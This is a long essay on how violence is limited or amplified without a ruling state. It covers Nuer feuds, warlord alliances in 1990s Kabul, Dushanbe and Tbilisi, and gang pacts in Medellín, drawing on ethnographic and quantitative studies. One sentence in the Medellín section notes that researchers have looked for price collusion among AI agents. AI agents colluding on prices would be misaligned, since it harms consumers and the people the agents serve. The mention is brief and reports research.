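*The Nuer*, by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1940), describes a people with even less government. About 300,000 Nuer lived in tribes of up to 45,000, and no one in a tribe could make others obey an order. Men fought over cows, grazing, adultery, or a dance ornament borrowed without permission, and nearly all older men had scars from a club or spear.

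A Nuer who had killed someone went straight to the home of a "leopard-skin chief", a ritual specialist with no power to command. Nobody could shed blood there, so he was safe while the dead man's relatives waited for him to leave. Some weeks later, when tempers had cooled, the chief found out how many cattle the killer's family could pay and asked the dead man's relatives to accept them. They were bound by honour to refuse. The chief insisted, sometimes threatening a curse, until they accepted, saying they did so only out of respect for him.

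Full compensation for a killing was 40 to 50 cattle. After about twenty had changed hands, the killer's relatives could move around in reasonable safety. The dead man's family used some of the cattle to marry a wife in his name, so that he would have heirs. They might also hope that her son would avenge him one day, because the Nuer believed a feud never really ended.

How well this worked depended on how close together the two sides lived. Men of the same village fought with clubs to avoid a death that would split the community, and when somebody did die, they settled quickly. If a man wounded someone from a nearby village, his people would send over the spear for magical treatment and a sheep for sacrifice, to show that they did not want a feud. Killings between larger divisions of a tribe often went unsettled for years, and nobody offered compensation for killings between tribes.

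The size of a fight grew in the same way. The Lou tribe had two main divisions, each made up of several layers of smaller sections. If the Leng section fought the neighbouring Nyarkwac section, the villages in each came to its aid. But if Nyarkwac quarrelled with the larger Rumjok section, Leng set aside its own feud and joined Nyarkwac. All three stood together against the other half of the tribe, and in theory the whole tribe united against outsiders. If each of the smallest sections has 500 fighting men and every larger unit contains two of the next size down, the theft of a cow could start a fight involving up to 1,000 men when the thief and the owner come from neighbouring sections, and up to 4,000 when they come from different units two levels higher.

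The calm parts of this picture call for some caution. Evans-Pritchard lived with the Nuer for about a year, after British forces had bombed and machine-gunned their camps and subdued them. Fear of the government had already made large fights less common. He knew how ordinary disputes were mediated only from what people told him, and he concluded that Nuer very rarely obtained redress without force or the threat of it. How well a man could pursue a claim depended partly on how strong his relatives were.

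### Whether divided loyalties keep the peace

The anthropologist Max Gluckman drew a hopeful conclusion from this material in his 1950s essay "The Peace in the Feud". A Nuer man owed loyalty to his father's relatives, but he lived among other families and had married into another. If his cousins wanted revenge on his wife's brothers, he had good reasons to press for a settlement. Okamura and Glickman, in *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, cite Gluckman's view that a man who belongs to several groups is less firmly committed to each of them. Okamura adds that Gluckman expected this to limit disputes mainly at the local level.

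Nuer customs made such divided loyalties hard to ignore. Feuding families could not eat from the same dishes, even in someone else's home. Because villagers regularly ate in one another's houses, an unsettled killing disrupted meals for everyone. Nuer also told Evans-Pritchard that feuds were unlikely between groups that had often intermarried.

But his account also poses a problem for Gluckman, because fights were most frequent between neighbouring villages and small sections, whose people had the most to do with one another. Close contact gave people more to quarrel about as well as more reasons to make up. The evidence therefore supports the claim that divided loyalties shorten feuds better than the claim that they prevent fights. Divided loyalties also offered little protection against people far away, with whom a man did not share meals or have ties by marriage.

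### Raids on the Dinka

The neighbouring Dinka had no claim to compensation from the Nuer. Every Nuer tribe raided them at least every two or three years, taking cattle, young women and children. The raiders clubbed older women and babies to death and, when they attacked a village, threw the bodies into the burning huts. Evans-Pritchard (1940) notes in *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, a shorter account of the same people, that in wars between Nuer tribes nobody speared or enslaved women and children.

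The raids turned into conquest during the nineteenth century, when Nuer moved east across the Nile, took most of the Dinka land there and enlarged their territory roughly fourfold. They raided from a captured camp for a season, settled, and then raided the next area until the Dinka withdrew.

Marshall Sahlins proposed the best-known explanation in 1961, and Turton summarises it in *A Journey Made Them*. Sahlins thought the Nuer had an advantage over their neighbours because their kin groups combined at ever higher levels, so a small group on the frontier could call on many others. One objection is that the Dinka may have had the same advantage. Evans-Pritchard thought their political system was very similar to that of the Nuer, though Sahlins did not count them as organised this way. Another objection is that even joint Nuer campaigns were fairly loose, with allied tribes operating independently.

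Conquest also did not make the Nuer and Dinka permanent enemies. Johnson's *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* found that after the conquest, Nuer absorbed many Dinka and married into their families. Some Nuer groups became closer to Dinka neighbours than to distant Nuer. Dinka with Nuer relatives had people who might stand up for them, which fits Gluckman's argument fairly well.

Evans-Pritchard speculated that Nuer tribes seldom fought each other because the Dinka had herds that were easier to take. If he was right, the Nuer had peace among themselves partly because they raided outsiders instead, much as the FDLR in eastern Congo spared the villages it taxed and robbed others further away.

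### A test on 145 African ethnic groups

Anthropologists call the Nuer arrangement a segmentary lineage system. People trace descent through one parent's line, and branches of the family tree act as political units that unite against more distant branches. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, tested whether such societies have more conflict. They read ethnographies, mostly from the 1940s to the 1970s, and classified a group as segmentary if it traced descent through one line, if its branches shaped political allegiance and administration, and if closer relatives lived nearer each other. They could classify 145 groups, covering about 38% of sub-Saharan Africa's population, and 74 of these were segmentary. They then counted the conflicts recorded in each group's homeland from 1997 to 2014.

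Segmentary groups had more conflict by every measure, and adjusting for country, geography and history hardly changed the difference. Moscona and colleagues describe it as roughly double the number of deadly incidents, but their estimates are in logarithms. Converting them back gives about three times as many deadly incidents, four times as many deaths, and 2.4 times as many months with deadly fighting, though these ratios apply to each count plus one. The difference appeared in fighting between rebels and governments and in local fights within a group.

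Moscona and colleagues tested whether segmentary groups have more conflict simply because they live in more dangerous places. They studied 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one was segmentary, comparing 10-by-10-kilometre squares of land within 60 kilometres of the border. Conflict rose abruptly on the segmentary side, but elevation, climate, mineral deposits and eight other features did not change abruptly. They found no such jump in conflict between neighbours that differed in how centralised they had been but not in kinship.

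The difference at the border was smaller, at 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 to 0.62 between whole groups. One reason is that people from both groups live near the border. In places where surveys recorded who lived there, allowing for this mixture made the estimate about 3.5 times larger, which is near the lower end of the range for whole groups.

The difference was also greater for larger incidents. The ratios below convert the published estimates in the same way.

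| Deaths in the incident | Average number of incidents per group | Segmentary groups compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.1 times as many |
| 1–10 | 41 | 3.1 times as many |
| 11–100 | 12 | 3.8 times as many |
| More than 100 | 2.5 | 9.5 times as many |

The last ratio is imprecise because such massacres and battles are rare, and the data are consistent with anything from about 4 to 25. But the pattern is what anthropologists would expect if obligations to relatives draw more people into a fight. Fighting between sides that had already clashed within the past month was nearly five times as common in segmentary groups as in other groups, while other incidents were 2.7 times as common.

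Conflicts also lasted longer. On average, a conflict had an 18% chance of ending in a given year, and segmentary organisation lowered that chance by about 8 percentage points. The evidence that it made new conflicts more likely was much weaker. Moscona and colleagues found no sign that poverty, inequality or exclusion from national politics explained the results.

The study's conflict records rarely name the ethnic groups involved, so a battle counts towards the group on whose land it took place, regardless of who fought it. The border comparison cannot rule out the effect of some other custom that changes at the same border. More fighting also does not always mean less protection. In eastern Congo, the Rega used their kinship ties to raise self-defence groups against the FDLR, and those battles count as conflict just as a massacre would.

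### Fewer small killings, larger battles

Nuer men from the same village fought each other with clubs because they feared that a death would start a feud. They were also reluctant to fight the next village, because every man would join in and many would die. The obligation to avenge a relative discouraged killing in both cases, but once fighting began, the same obligation drew in people who had no part in the quarrel. Collective revenge can therefore reduce small-scale violence while making large fights larger.

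The evidence for these two effects is unequal. Moscona and colleagues provide strong evidence that segmentary kinship goes with larger and longer conflicts. Incidents without deaths were also twice as common in segmentary societies. This does not refute the claim that the threat of revenge prevents small conflicts, because the data cover political violence and leave out most murders and brawls. The study also compares segmentary groups with societies organised around village chiefs or age groups, which have other ways of settling disputes, rather than with people who have none. The case for restraint rests mainly on what Nuer told one anthropologist, and on similar accounts from Somalia and Iceland.

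If both effects are real, collective revenge can make most years more peaceful and still increase total deaths. Suppose that without collective revenge a district has 10 killings a year. Fear of revenge halves that to 5, but each killing now has a 5% chance of setting off a battle in which 40 people die. Battles then add an average of 10 deaths a year, for a total of 15. In about three years out of four there is no battle, and the district has half as many deaths as it would without collective revenge.

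## Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Georgia in the 1990s: how coalitions of warlords form and break

Unlike the Nuer, for whom kinship largely settled who joined whose fight, the warlords of Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Georgia chose their allies and often switched. In all three countries, militias with Soviet-made weapons fought over the capital in the early 1990s, as Soviet power collapsed. In Kabul they kept fighting until the Taliban, a newer movement, conquered the city. In Dushanbe and Tbilisi, the warlords installed a civilian leader and took posts in his ministries, but each leader later got rid of most of them.

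### Five switches in Kabul

When the Soviet-backed government of Afghanistan fell in April 1992, four large factions converged on Kabul, none of them able to hold the country alone. Ahmad Shah Massoud led a mainly Tajik force. Abdul Rashid Dostum commanded Uzbek militiamen who had fought for the old government until earlier that year. Abdul Ali Mazari led the main party of the Hazaras, a mostly Shia minority, and Gulbuddin Hekmatyar led a mainly Pashtun party that Pakistan had long favoured.

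| Date | On Massoud's side | Against him |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | Dostum, Mazari | Hekmatyar |
| Early 1993 | Dostum | Hekmatyar, Mazari |
| January 1994 | No other large faction | Hekmatyar, Mazari, Dostum |
| June 1996 | Hekmatyar | The Taliban |
| October 1996 | Dostum, Mazari's successors | The Taliban |

Massoud's party held the presidency from mid-1992, and his partners thought he gave them too little. Mazari went over to Hekmatyar, whose men he had been fighting. Dostum had helped put the new government in power but never got a major post in it. He stood aside for much of 1993, then joined Mazari and Hekmatyar in an attack on Kabul. The attack failed, but the shelling went on. By one common estimate, the fighting killed about 25,000 people in the city in 1994, most of them civilians.

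### Why allies desert a winner

Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* attributes such switches to the factions' relative strength. Every group wants to belong to a coalition large enough to win but with as few partners as possible, because the partners will divide the government among themselves. The weaker members also face the commitment problem, because their strongest ally will no longer need them after victory. They may therefore prefer to change sides and prolong the war.

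Suppose factions A, B and C have 36%, 33% and 31% of the country's fighters. Any two can defeat the third, and the winners divide the state's income in proportion to their strength. C would get 31/64 of the income, or 48%, in a coalition with B, but only 31/67, or 46%, in a coalition with A. B also does better with C (52%) than with A (48%), so B and C unite against A, the strongest faction.

B and C win a battle against A, and B takes over some of A's men, so that A now has 31%, B 38% and C 31%. C would now get 45% of the income with B and 50% with A. A also prefers C to B, so C changes sides and the war continues. C would have another reason to switch if it doubted B's promises. If B and C finished off A, C would face B alone, and with a decisiveness of 4 it would win that contest only 31% of the time, compared with an even chance against A.

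B's gain of only five percentage points reversed the alliance. In a lopsided war, the same gain would have changed nothing. If the factions had 60%, 22% and 18% of the fighters, the largest could lose five points and still outnumber the other two together. Christia therefore expects alliances to change most often where strength is roughly balanced. She contrasts Lebanon, where the government was weak, with Guatemala, where it was strong.

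Real bargaining is probably even less stable than this example, because factions need not divide the income in proportion to strength. Suppose B and C agree to take half each. A, which would get nothing, can offer C 60% and keep 40%. B can then offer C 70% and keep 30%. Whatever two factions agree on, the third can make one of them a better offer. If nobody can enforce a promise and war does them little harm, three factions of nearly equal strength could keep changing partners forever, even if none of them misjudges anything.

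### Alliances in 53 civil wars

Christia examined how common such switching was in 53 civil wars with more than two sides, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of them, and three or more times in 27. On average, 46% of the groups present at the start of a war later split or went through an internal takeover. Only six wars had no splits or takeovers.

Christia connects the splits to defeats. Losses usually fall harder on some parts of a group than on others, and local leaders who have lost men begin to doubt that they are on the winning side. They tend to break away along regional lines or leadership rivalries that predate the war. Each split changes the balance of strength, which gives the other groups a reason to reconsider their alliances. Mazari's party split in this way in 1994, when one wing sided with Massoud.

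Alliances changed about once a year in Kabul, compared with once every three years in the average war. The Afghan case is a good illustration of how coalitions break up, but they usually do so more slowly.

Christia also uses these figures against the view that ethnicity or religion determines who fights whom. Warlords usually justified an alliance by citing a shared faith, language or region, but she argues that they chose the ally first and found the justification afterwards. Her evidence is that alliances shifted during these wars while ethnic and religious differences hardly changed, and that leaders dropped each justification when the alliance ended. The differences between Hazaras and Pashtuns were no smaller in 1993 than in 1992, but the Hazara leader Mazari had moved from fighting the Pashtun leader Hekmatyar to fighting beside him.

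This argument is partly persuasive. A cause that stays the same can't explain why an alliance changed, though it might explain why some alliances last longer than others. But other things besides strength can change quickly in a war. A foreign government may cut off its money, or two commanders may quarrel. Christia's theory also allows a weak group either to join a rising power or to abandon it, depending on whether the group trusts the winner to let it keep its position. Without a separate way to measure that trust, it is easier to use the theory to explain a switch than to predict one.

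Identity still mattered inside the factions. Christia found that factions held together better than alliances did, which she attributes to greater trust among members and better means of punishing deserters. Leaders also invented stories about shared identity, which suggests that their followers cared about it.

### How the Taliban took Kabul

The Taliban, a religious movement from the Pashtun south, appeared in late 1994 and soon had Pakistan's support. In February 1995 they overran Hekmatyar's bases outside Kabul. Massoud then attacked Mazari, who made a deal with the Taliban and let them into his positions in the west of the city. They took him prisoner, and he died in their custody. He had joined the strongest force without any guarantee that it would not turn on him. Christia thinks this risk keeps weak groups from siding with a winner.

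Massoud pushed the Taliban back from Kabul that spring. Hekmatyar, who had spent four years trying to take the city, joined its government in June 1996, but by then he had few troops to offer. The Taliban, many of whose fighters had previously served in other factions, entered Kabul in late September, after Massoud withdrew to the north. In Christia's account, the constant switching of sides had prevented any faction from winning, and this eventually allowed the Taliban to win over many of the factions' commanders.

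Massoud, Dostum and the Hazaras united only then, and even that coalition was fragile. In May 1997 Abdul Malik, an Uzbek commander who had turned against Dostum, agreed to share power with the Taliban and let them into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. He changed his mind two days later, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*. The Taliban returned in August 1998 and killed perhaps 2,000 people there, most of them Hazara civilians. By that autumn they held almost 90% of the country, and their victory had ended most of the fighting among the factions.

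### Why militias in Tajikistan and Georgia accepted a president

The militias in Tajikistan and Georgia were much smaller than the Afghan factions. Driscoll (2007), in *Exiting Anarchy*, describes dozens of private armies, most with 40 to 100 men. They recruited through families, neighbourhoods and criminal networks, and bought or took their weapons from Soviet garrisons. The large movements that journalists wrote about were loose coalitions of these groups.

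In Georgia, two warlords drove out the elected president, Zviad Gamsakhurdia, in January 1992. Tengiz Kitovani led the National Guard, and Jaba Ioseliani led a sworn band called the Mkhedrioni. Ioseliani and many of his men had criminal records, according to his obituary in The Independent. In March the two warlords brought back Eduard Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister whom Western governments knew and liked. Kitovani supposedly warned that he and Ioseliani would be "dogs on a leash or jailed" within five years, though Driscoll thinks somebody probably made up the quotation later.

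At first the warlords had little to fear, because they sat with Shevardnadze and the prime minister on a council where each of the four could veto any decision. Kitovani became defence minister, and one of Ioseliani's lieutenants took over the interior ministry. In August 1992 Kitovani's men, now the national army, invaded the breakaway region of Abkhazia. They lost the war a year later, and about 200,000 Georgians fled.

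In Tajikistan, a coalition of militias called the Popular Front fought a loose opposition of Islamists, democrats and people from neglected regions. One of the Front's founders, Safarali Kenjayev, seized the capital in October 1992, but neither the other militias nor the Russian garrison backed him, and he held it for only about eighteen hours. A month later, parliament met on a collective farm while the Front's commanders watched, and chose Emomali Rakhmonov as head of state. He was an almost unknown farm director whose sponsor, Sangak Safarov, had spent 23 years in prison for murder.

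The Front took Dushanbe for good in December, and its commanders received control of the interior ministry, the army and the secret police. Its militias drove at least 100,000 people out of the southern lowlands. Many crossed a river into Afghanistan in midwinter.

Driscoll (2014), in *Warlord Politics After the Post-Soviet Wars*, argues that these warlords had the guns but needed a president to get what only a recognised government could receive. Foreign states would give aid, loans and a seat at the United Nations to a president but not to a gang leader. Companies that wanted to build a pipeline or sell cigarettes in the capital also needed a government to deal with. The warlords expected to take their share of this money as ministers, police chiefs and customs officers while keeping their men.

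They also knew that the president might cheat them. Driscoll's model shows why they might accept him anyway. Suppose four equal warlords fight over a state with an income of 64, and fighting costs each of them 4. Each can expect a quarter of 64, minus 4, or 12. If at least two of them install a president, foreign recognition raises the state's income to 100. Any warlord inside the government can attempt a coup, which costs 4 and has a 25% chance of winning him everything, so it is worth 21 to him. The president needs two warlords to stay in power, so he pays two of them 21 each, gives the others nothing and keeps 58.

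A warlord who joins doesn't know whether he will be one of those two. If three join, each can expect two-thirds of 21, or 14, and if all four join, half of 21, or 10.5. Suppose a warlord who stays out can earn 12 from a mountain base or a foreign patron. Three will join and the fourth will stay out. If the fourth loses his base or patron and can earn only 5 outside, he will join too.

All four then expect 10.5, less than the 12 they would have had if they had all kept fighting. But none can restart the war alone, because the others are enough to keep the president in office, and each does better inside the coalition than outside it. War also remains possible in this model, however large the prize, because a warlord who expects all the others to fight gains nothing by backing a president on his own.

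### Recognition brought more militias first

The prize took time to end the violence. In both capitals the number of militias rose after the new leaders took office, and the streets stayed dangerous until late 1994 in Dushanbe and the summer of 1995 in Tbilisi. Driscoll explains this as a contest for places in the new governments. A commander with few men could easily lose his post, so commanders recruited. Newcomers hoped to cause enough trouble that somebody would buy them off. Young men who had avoided the war joined up for the chance of a job in the police or the border guards, where they could smuggle and collect bribes.

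Ordinary people had to pay all of them. One man in Dushanbe sold copies of his Led Zeppelin tapes on the street. Government employees, the tax police, soldiers and men who claimed to work for the mayor each took what they wanted. A friend told Driscoll that the man had expected somebody to steal from him, but "he didn't count on lots of different people stealing". He gave up the business. In the terms used here, taxation had become predation because too many armed groups were collecting at once.

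The militias left the streets within days once it became clear which commanders would keep their posts. In Tajikistan, Rakhmonov won a doubtful election in November 1994 and promoted men from his own region over his allies. Russia accepted the result and sent 15 billion roubles, which paid government salaries for the first time since independence.

In Georgia, a car bomb nearly killed Shevardnadze in August 1995. Most people blamed Ioseliani and the security minister, Igor Giorgadze. Ioseliani's own followers in the interior ministry hurried to arrest Ioseliani, because a patron who had lost his position could no longer give them jobs. Kitovani, who had joined Ioseliani in inviting Shevardnadze home less than four years earlier, was already in prison.

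Fighters' loyalty to their commanders had always been conditional. Of the 173 former fighters Driscoll interviewed, nearly half of the Georgians and a quarter of the Tajiks had changed commanders at least once during their country's civil war. He attributes the difference to Tajik militias relying more on extended families. A warlord's fighters could therefore leave him even if he had not been defeated, which made it much easier for a president to remove him.

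### What happened to 97 Tajik commanders

Driscoll (2009), in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?*, tried to trace every commander who had led a militia in the Tajik war. He and his researchers identified 97 of them from newspapers, embassy reports and interviews. Of these, 58 joined the state, 34 in 1992 and 24 under a 1997 peace agreement with the opposition. Most of the other 39 died in the war. A few fled, turned to crime or refused to compromise.

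By December 2006, only 16 of the 58 were still in the security services. The government had removed about three a year. Roughly a quarter of the departures were deaths. A few men retired safely and some moved to civilian posts, but many of those who lost their positions were later imprisoned, exiled or killed.

Having fought on the winning side did not help. Commanders from the Popular Front lost their posts about as quickly as the former rebels who joined in 1997, once Driscoll allowed for their regions of origin. Commanders with large armies lasted no longer than those with small ones. Three other characteristics did make a difference:

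| Commanders | Median years in the state | Median for all others |
|---|---|---|
| From Hissor and Uzbek areas | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| From the Pamir mountains | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| With careers in the Soviet army, police or KGB | 11.6 | 6.3 |

The first group had helped win the war, but Driscoll thinks its ties to Uzbekistan made it dangerous, because a commander backed by a foreign army could attempt a coup. The Pamiris had mostly fought for the losing side. They came from a remote region, had no foreign patron and had no real prospect of taking the capital, so the president could safely leave them alone. The former Soviet officers perhaps had better information and could coordinate with each other.

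Mahmud Khudoiberdiev's career shows how President Rakhmonov gained power over the warlords. Khudoiberdiev, a commander supported by Uzbekistan, changed sides five times in the 1990s. In early 1996 he and another warlord surrounded Dushanbe, and Rakhmonov gave them government posts to end the threat. Khudoiberdiev rebelled again in August 1997, but by then former opposition militias had joined Rakhmonov's side, and they helped to defeat him. Three Popular Front commanders led the attack on him. One of them later received a life sentence, and Rakhmonov dismissed the other two. Each time Rakhmonov won over more commanders than he needed, he could do without some of the old ones.

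The count is good evidence that joining the government was a gamble most warlords eventually lost, but weaker evidence about why particular men lost. Driscoll admits that if the Uzbeks had survived and the Soviet officers had not, people would have found an explanation for that too. Because the count covers only 58 commanders, he could also have missed a moderate advantage for those with large armies.

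Shesterinina (2018), in *Author-Critic Forum*, raises a more basic doubt about Driscoll's argument, which requires warlords to have foreseen foreign aid and planned for it. Driscoll interviewed former fighters about ten years later, when they already knew that the aid had come, so they may have been repeating an explanation that spread afterwards. The United States gave Georgia more than $700 million between 1995 and 2000, mostly after the militias had gone, but this timing doesn't show whether the warlords had planned for the aid or were lucky. The weaker claim, that warlords wanted the ministries for the bribes and smuggling, requires much less foresight and has better support.

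### Prize, patron or balance of strength

Afghanistan also had foreign recognition, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation. Massoud's party controlled a government with a seat at the United Nations, and kept the seat after losing Kabul. But that government received little aid, while foreign states sent weapons and money directly to the factions. Pakistan supported Hekmatyar and later the Taliban, Iran supported the Hazaras, and Uzbekistan supported Dostum. In Driscoll's model, warlords have little reason to join a government when the prize is small and they can make a good living outside it. But a large prize can also make matters worse when nobody yet controls the capital, as in Somalia, where faction leaders fought for places in a future government that donors would pay for.

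In both Dushanbe and Tbilisi, a coalition had won the capital by force before much foreign aid arrived, so the fighting had already decided who would share the money. The aid gave the winners something to divide, which helps explain why they stayed together for a while, but it is a weaker explanation for why the war over the capital stopped.

The evidence for the role of patrons is somewhat stronger, because it includes differences within a single country. Warlords in Tbilisi had nowhere else to go and joined the Georgian government, while leaders in Abkhazia and South Ossetia had Russian protection and stayed out. Those leaders also wanted independence, which Ioseliani's men in Tbilisi did not, so protection may not have been the only reason. In Tajikistan, opposition militias could retreat into northern Afghanistan for years. They made peace in 1997, after Massoud had stopped sheltering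 them.

Sources disagree about how much Russia contributed to that peace. The UK government's *Tajikistan case study* says the crucial causes included the military stalemate, the militias' pledges to the government, and the determination of all the foreign powers to force an agreement. Driscoll told Eurasianet that both wars ended through "micro-level" negotiations rather than international intervention. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because foreign powers made those local deals more attractive by supporting the president and closing off the alternatives, even though Russia did not choose which commander got which ministry.

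The number and size of the armed groups probably also mattered. Each large Afghan faction could ruin Kabul on its own, so any government had to satisfy all of them. Few Tajik militias could threaten the president alone, and he could remove one without the others intervening. The Georgian warlords were larger relative to the state, but their men deserted them. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there are only three countries and they differed in prizes, patrons and group sizes.

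In all three countries, the balance of power among warlords ended with one ruler. The Taliban conquered rival factions and bought off many of their commanders, while Rakhmonov in Tajikistan and Shevardnadze in Georgia began as the weakest men in governments full of warlords and outlasted nearly all of them. By the end of 2006, Rakhmonov had dismissed the last opposition commander in his cabinet and changed the constitution so he could stay in office until 2020. Shevardnadze's rule never extended to Abkhazia or South Ossetia, where Russia kept other armed leaders in place.

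## Medellín and Port-au-Prince: what happens when gangs stop fighting each other

The warlords of Dushanbe and Tbilisi came under presidents who could dismiss them. The gangs of Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, and Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, never joined their governments in that way, but in each city they reached agreements with each other. Medellín's gangs ended a war in about 2013, and the murder rate fell to a small fraction of its earlier level. In Port-au-Prince, two rival federations merged in 2023 and attacked the state together a few months later. Since then, killings have stayed very high and more than a million Haitians have fled their homes.

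### Four hundred gangs under fewer than twenty

Nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood in Medellín has a street gang, called a combo. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) counted about 350 combos in the city and 400 in the metropolitan area. They interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of them in prison. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members, controls a few square blocks and makes most of its money by selling cocaine and marijuana there. Its borders are usually old, and most locals know them.

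The combos buy drugs wholesale from 17 to 19 senior groups called razones. *Understanding criminal organizations* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the razones have 250 to 500 men in total, compared with roughly 8,000 to 12,000 in the combos. Most combos choose their own leader and keep their own profits, but they rely on a razón for military help and to settle disputes with their neighbours. A few razones run their combos directly. One of them, Los Triana, appoints leaders from outside the neighbourhood, rotates them and pays them a salary with bonuses.

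The combos therefore have an authority above them, though it isn't the government. The razones have none, since no razón dominates the others and no court enforces their promises to each other, so their dealings are better evidence than the combos' about rivals without a ruler.

### A war and a pact

| Year | Homicides per 100,000 people | Situation in Medellín |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 380 | Pablo Escobar's drug cartel is at war with the state |
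| 2002 | 180 | Gangs, guerrillas and paramilitaries fight over neighbourhoods |
| 2007 | 34 | One boss, Don Berna, stands above most gangs |
| After 2008 | 94 | Two razón leaders fight to succeed him |
| 2023 | 12 | The razones have had a pact for about ten years |

The 1991 figure is the commonly cited one, and the others come from Blattman's *Criminal malpractice* (2025). After police killed Escobar in 1993, Don Berna gathered the city's gangs into an organisation called La Oficina. He and other leaders forbade their men to kill police officers or other criminals without permission from above. He was not solely responsible for the fall in homicides after 2002, because that year the army also drove guerrilla militias out of the city's western hills.

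In 2008 the Colombian government extradited Don Berna to the United States, and the gangs split between two rival successors. Police captured one and in 2012 arrested the other, who had been winning. By then an outside cartel, the Clan del Golfo, had moved in and revived the fighting, so nobody could rule all the gangs as Don Berna had.

The razones then made peace, in what they call the Pact of the Machine Gun. Blattman dates it to 2013, while an article he wrote with two colleagues for the Modern War Institute gives 2012. He found little sign that the government arranged it. The bosses mainly wanted to get back to business, since the war had kept drug buyers away, put the bosses' photographs in the newspapers and sent many of them to prison.

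Under the pact, no razón may take over another's combo without permission. Informal boards settle disputes and adjust each group's territory and income to match its strength. These adjustments reduce the commitment problem, because a razón that has grown stronger can get more combos or drug corners without going to war, as long as the boards keep up with its growth.

Medellín's prisons make it easier to punish an unauthorised killing there than it would be in most places without a ruler. Most criminals expect to spend time in prison, where the bosses can make life hard for anyone who has ignored their orders. Colombia's government has also held rival leaders in the same prison wings, where they can negotiate face to face. Police have often directed their raids at the most violent gangs, which gives every gang another reason to avoid killing.

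In 2019 a dispute between two factions of razones began to push up the homicide rate. Imprisoned leaders from around the country were then transferred to the same holding cell for a few days, with a criminal intermediary they trusted. Within a month the rate was back to its usual level. This is good evidence that a few bosses can raise or lower the number of murders in Medellín, because little else in the city could have changed so quickly. It also suggests that the pact sometimes needs help from officials, though Blattman could not establish who arranged the transfer.

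### More gang rule near the police

In 2019 Blattman and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, asking how often the combo and the state stepped in when someone stole a motorbike, hit a spouse or refused to pay a debt. Across 17 such problems, the state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34 on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). In 31% of neighbourhoods, the combo was more responsive than the state. People also found the combo easier to contact and quicker to arrive.

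The usual explanation is that gangs govern where the state is absent. To test this, Blattman and colleagues used a 1987 reform in which the city council redrew Medellín's 6 districts as 16. Each district had its own police station and offices for settling disputes, so some blocks near the 13 new borders were now served from further away than before, while blocks just across the border were not. Over the next three decades, the city nearly tripled the number of police officers per resident and spent about twenty times as much on security. Blocks closer to their district's station and offices were better placed to benefit.

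The researchers compared about 570 pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of a new border. In the median pair, the reform had moved one block's headquarters about 400 metres further away. Combos governed about 24% more on blocks that were 400 metres closer to the state, and residents rated them 18% easier and quicker to reach. State services were about 11% better on those blocks, but that difference could be due to chance. The same combo often controlled both blocks, so the study mainly shows where gangs put their effort within their own territory.

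Gang leaders said they kept order to protect their drug sales. "If nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us and let us work," one member explained. Suppose a police visit costs a combo $50 in lost sales, and breaking up a street fight takes $20 worth of its members' time. Near a police station, where a fight has an 80% chance of bringing officers, breaking it up saves the combo $40 in sales on average. On a distant block, where the chance is 20%, it saves only $10, so the combo leaves the fight alone. If the drug corner sold so little that a visit cost only $10, breaking up fights wouldn't pay on either block.

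The results fit this reasoning fairly well. The effect was strongest where geography and income in the years around the reform predicted profitable drug markets, and close to zero where they predicted very unprofitable ones. There was less support for the leaders' other explanation, that governing makes residents loyal. Near profitable drug markets, people on blocks closer to the state trusted both the combo and the state less.

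Nobody recorded which blocks had gangs before 1987, and there are no data on police visits, so Blattman and colleagues could not check directly whether keeping order reduced those visits. Their study provides much stronger evidence that gangs did not retreat from the state than it does about why they didn't. If the gang leaders' account is right, a combo protects residents partly because a stronger armed actor is nearby, whereas Olson's stationary bandit spares farmers so that he can tax them again.

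### What residents pay

Most combos charge a weekly security fee, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. In the survey, 85% of people said the combo charged one in their neighbourhood, but only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents there said they paid it. The median payment was $1 a week for a household and $2 for a business, or about 3% of the business's profits. About half of respondents expected threats or violence if they refused. Blattman puts the total at roughly 150,000 payments a week, which at those rates would bring the gangs between $8 million and $16 million a year. Bus lines and delivery drivers from outside the neighbourhood pay much more and seldom get anything in return.

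Loan-sharking can cost a household far more. Loan sharks lend quickly to people banks turn away, charge high interest and use the threat of violence in place of collateral. Combo members often run such loans as a side business. Combos also collect debts, the service in which they most outdo the state. They scored 0.39 for stepping in when someone refuses to pay a large debt, while the state scored 0.22. Some combos openly decide disputes in favour of whoever hires them. If a borrower falls behind, the lender's own gang may therefore decide the dispute and collect the debt.

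Peace also makes it easier for gangs to agree on prices. Blattman and colleagues describe a case in Barrio Antioquia, the city's largest retail drug market, where seven combos supply 56 drug corners. When a new kind of marijuana became cheaper to produce, one corner cut its price from about $1 a packet to $0.66. Others complained to the razón, which called a meeting where they all agreed to charge $0.66. Buyers gained in this case, but the group could fix a higher price in the same way, and Blattman thinks prices across the city are close to what a monopolist would charge. In many neighbourhoods, combos also control who may sell eggs, cooking gas and other ordinary goods. Researchers have looked for similar collusion on prices among AI agents.

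In the terms used here, most of this is extortion rather than predation, since shops stay open and can pay again next week. Only 46% of residents said their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Some of the others feared who might replace it. The measures that reduce killing also tend to make the gangs richer and better organised, which the Modern War Institute article calls a "terrible trade-off".

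### The end of Medellín's peace talks

Under President Gustavo Petro, Colombia's government held formal talks with imprisoned gang leaders in Itagüí, just south of Medellín. Pulzo's *Polémica por continuidad de la mesa de Paz Urbana* (2026) reports that by May 2026 people were arguing over the talks' legitimacy and the fall in homicides. The talks cannot explain most of that fall, because the razones had made their pact about ten years earlier.

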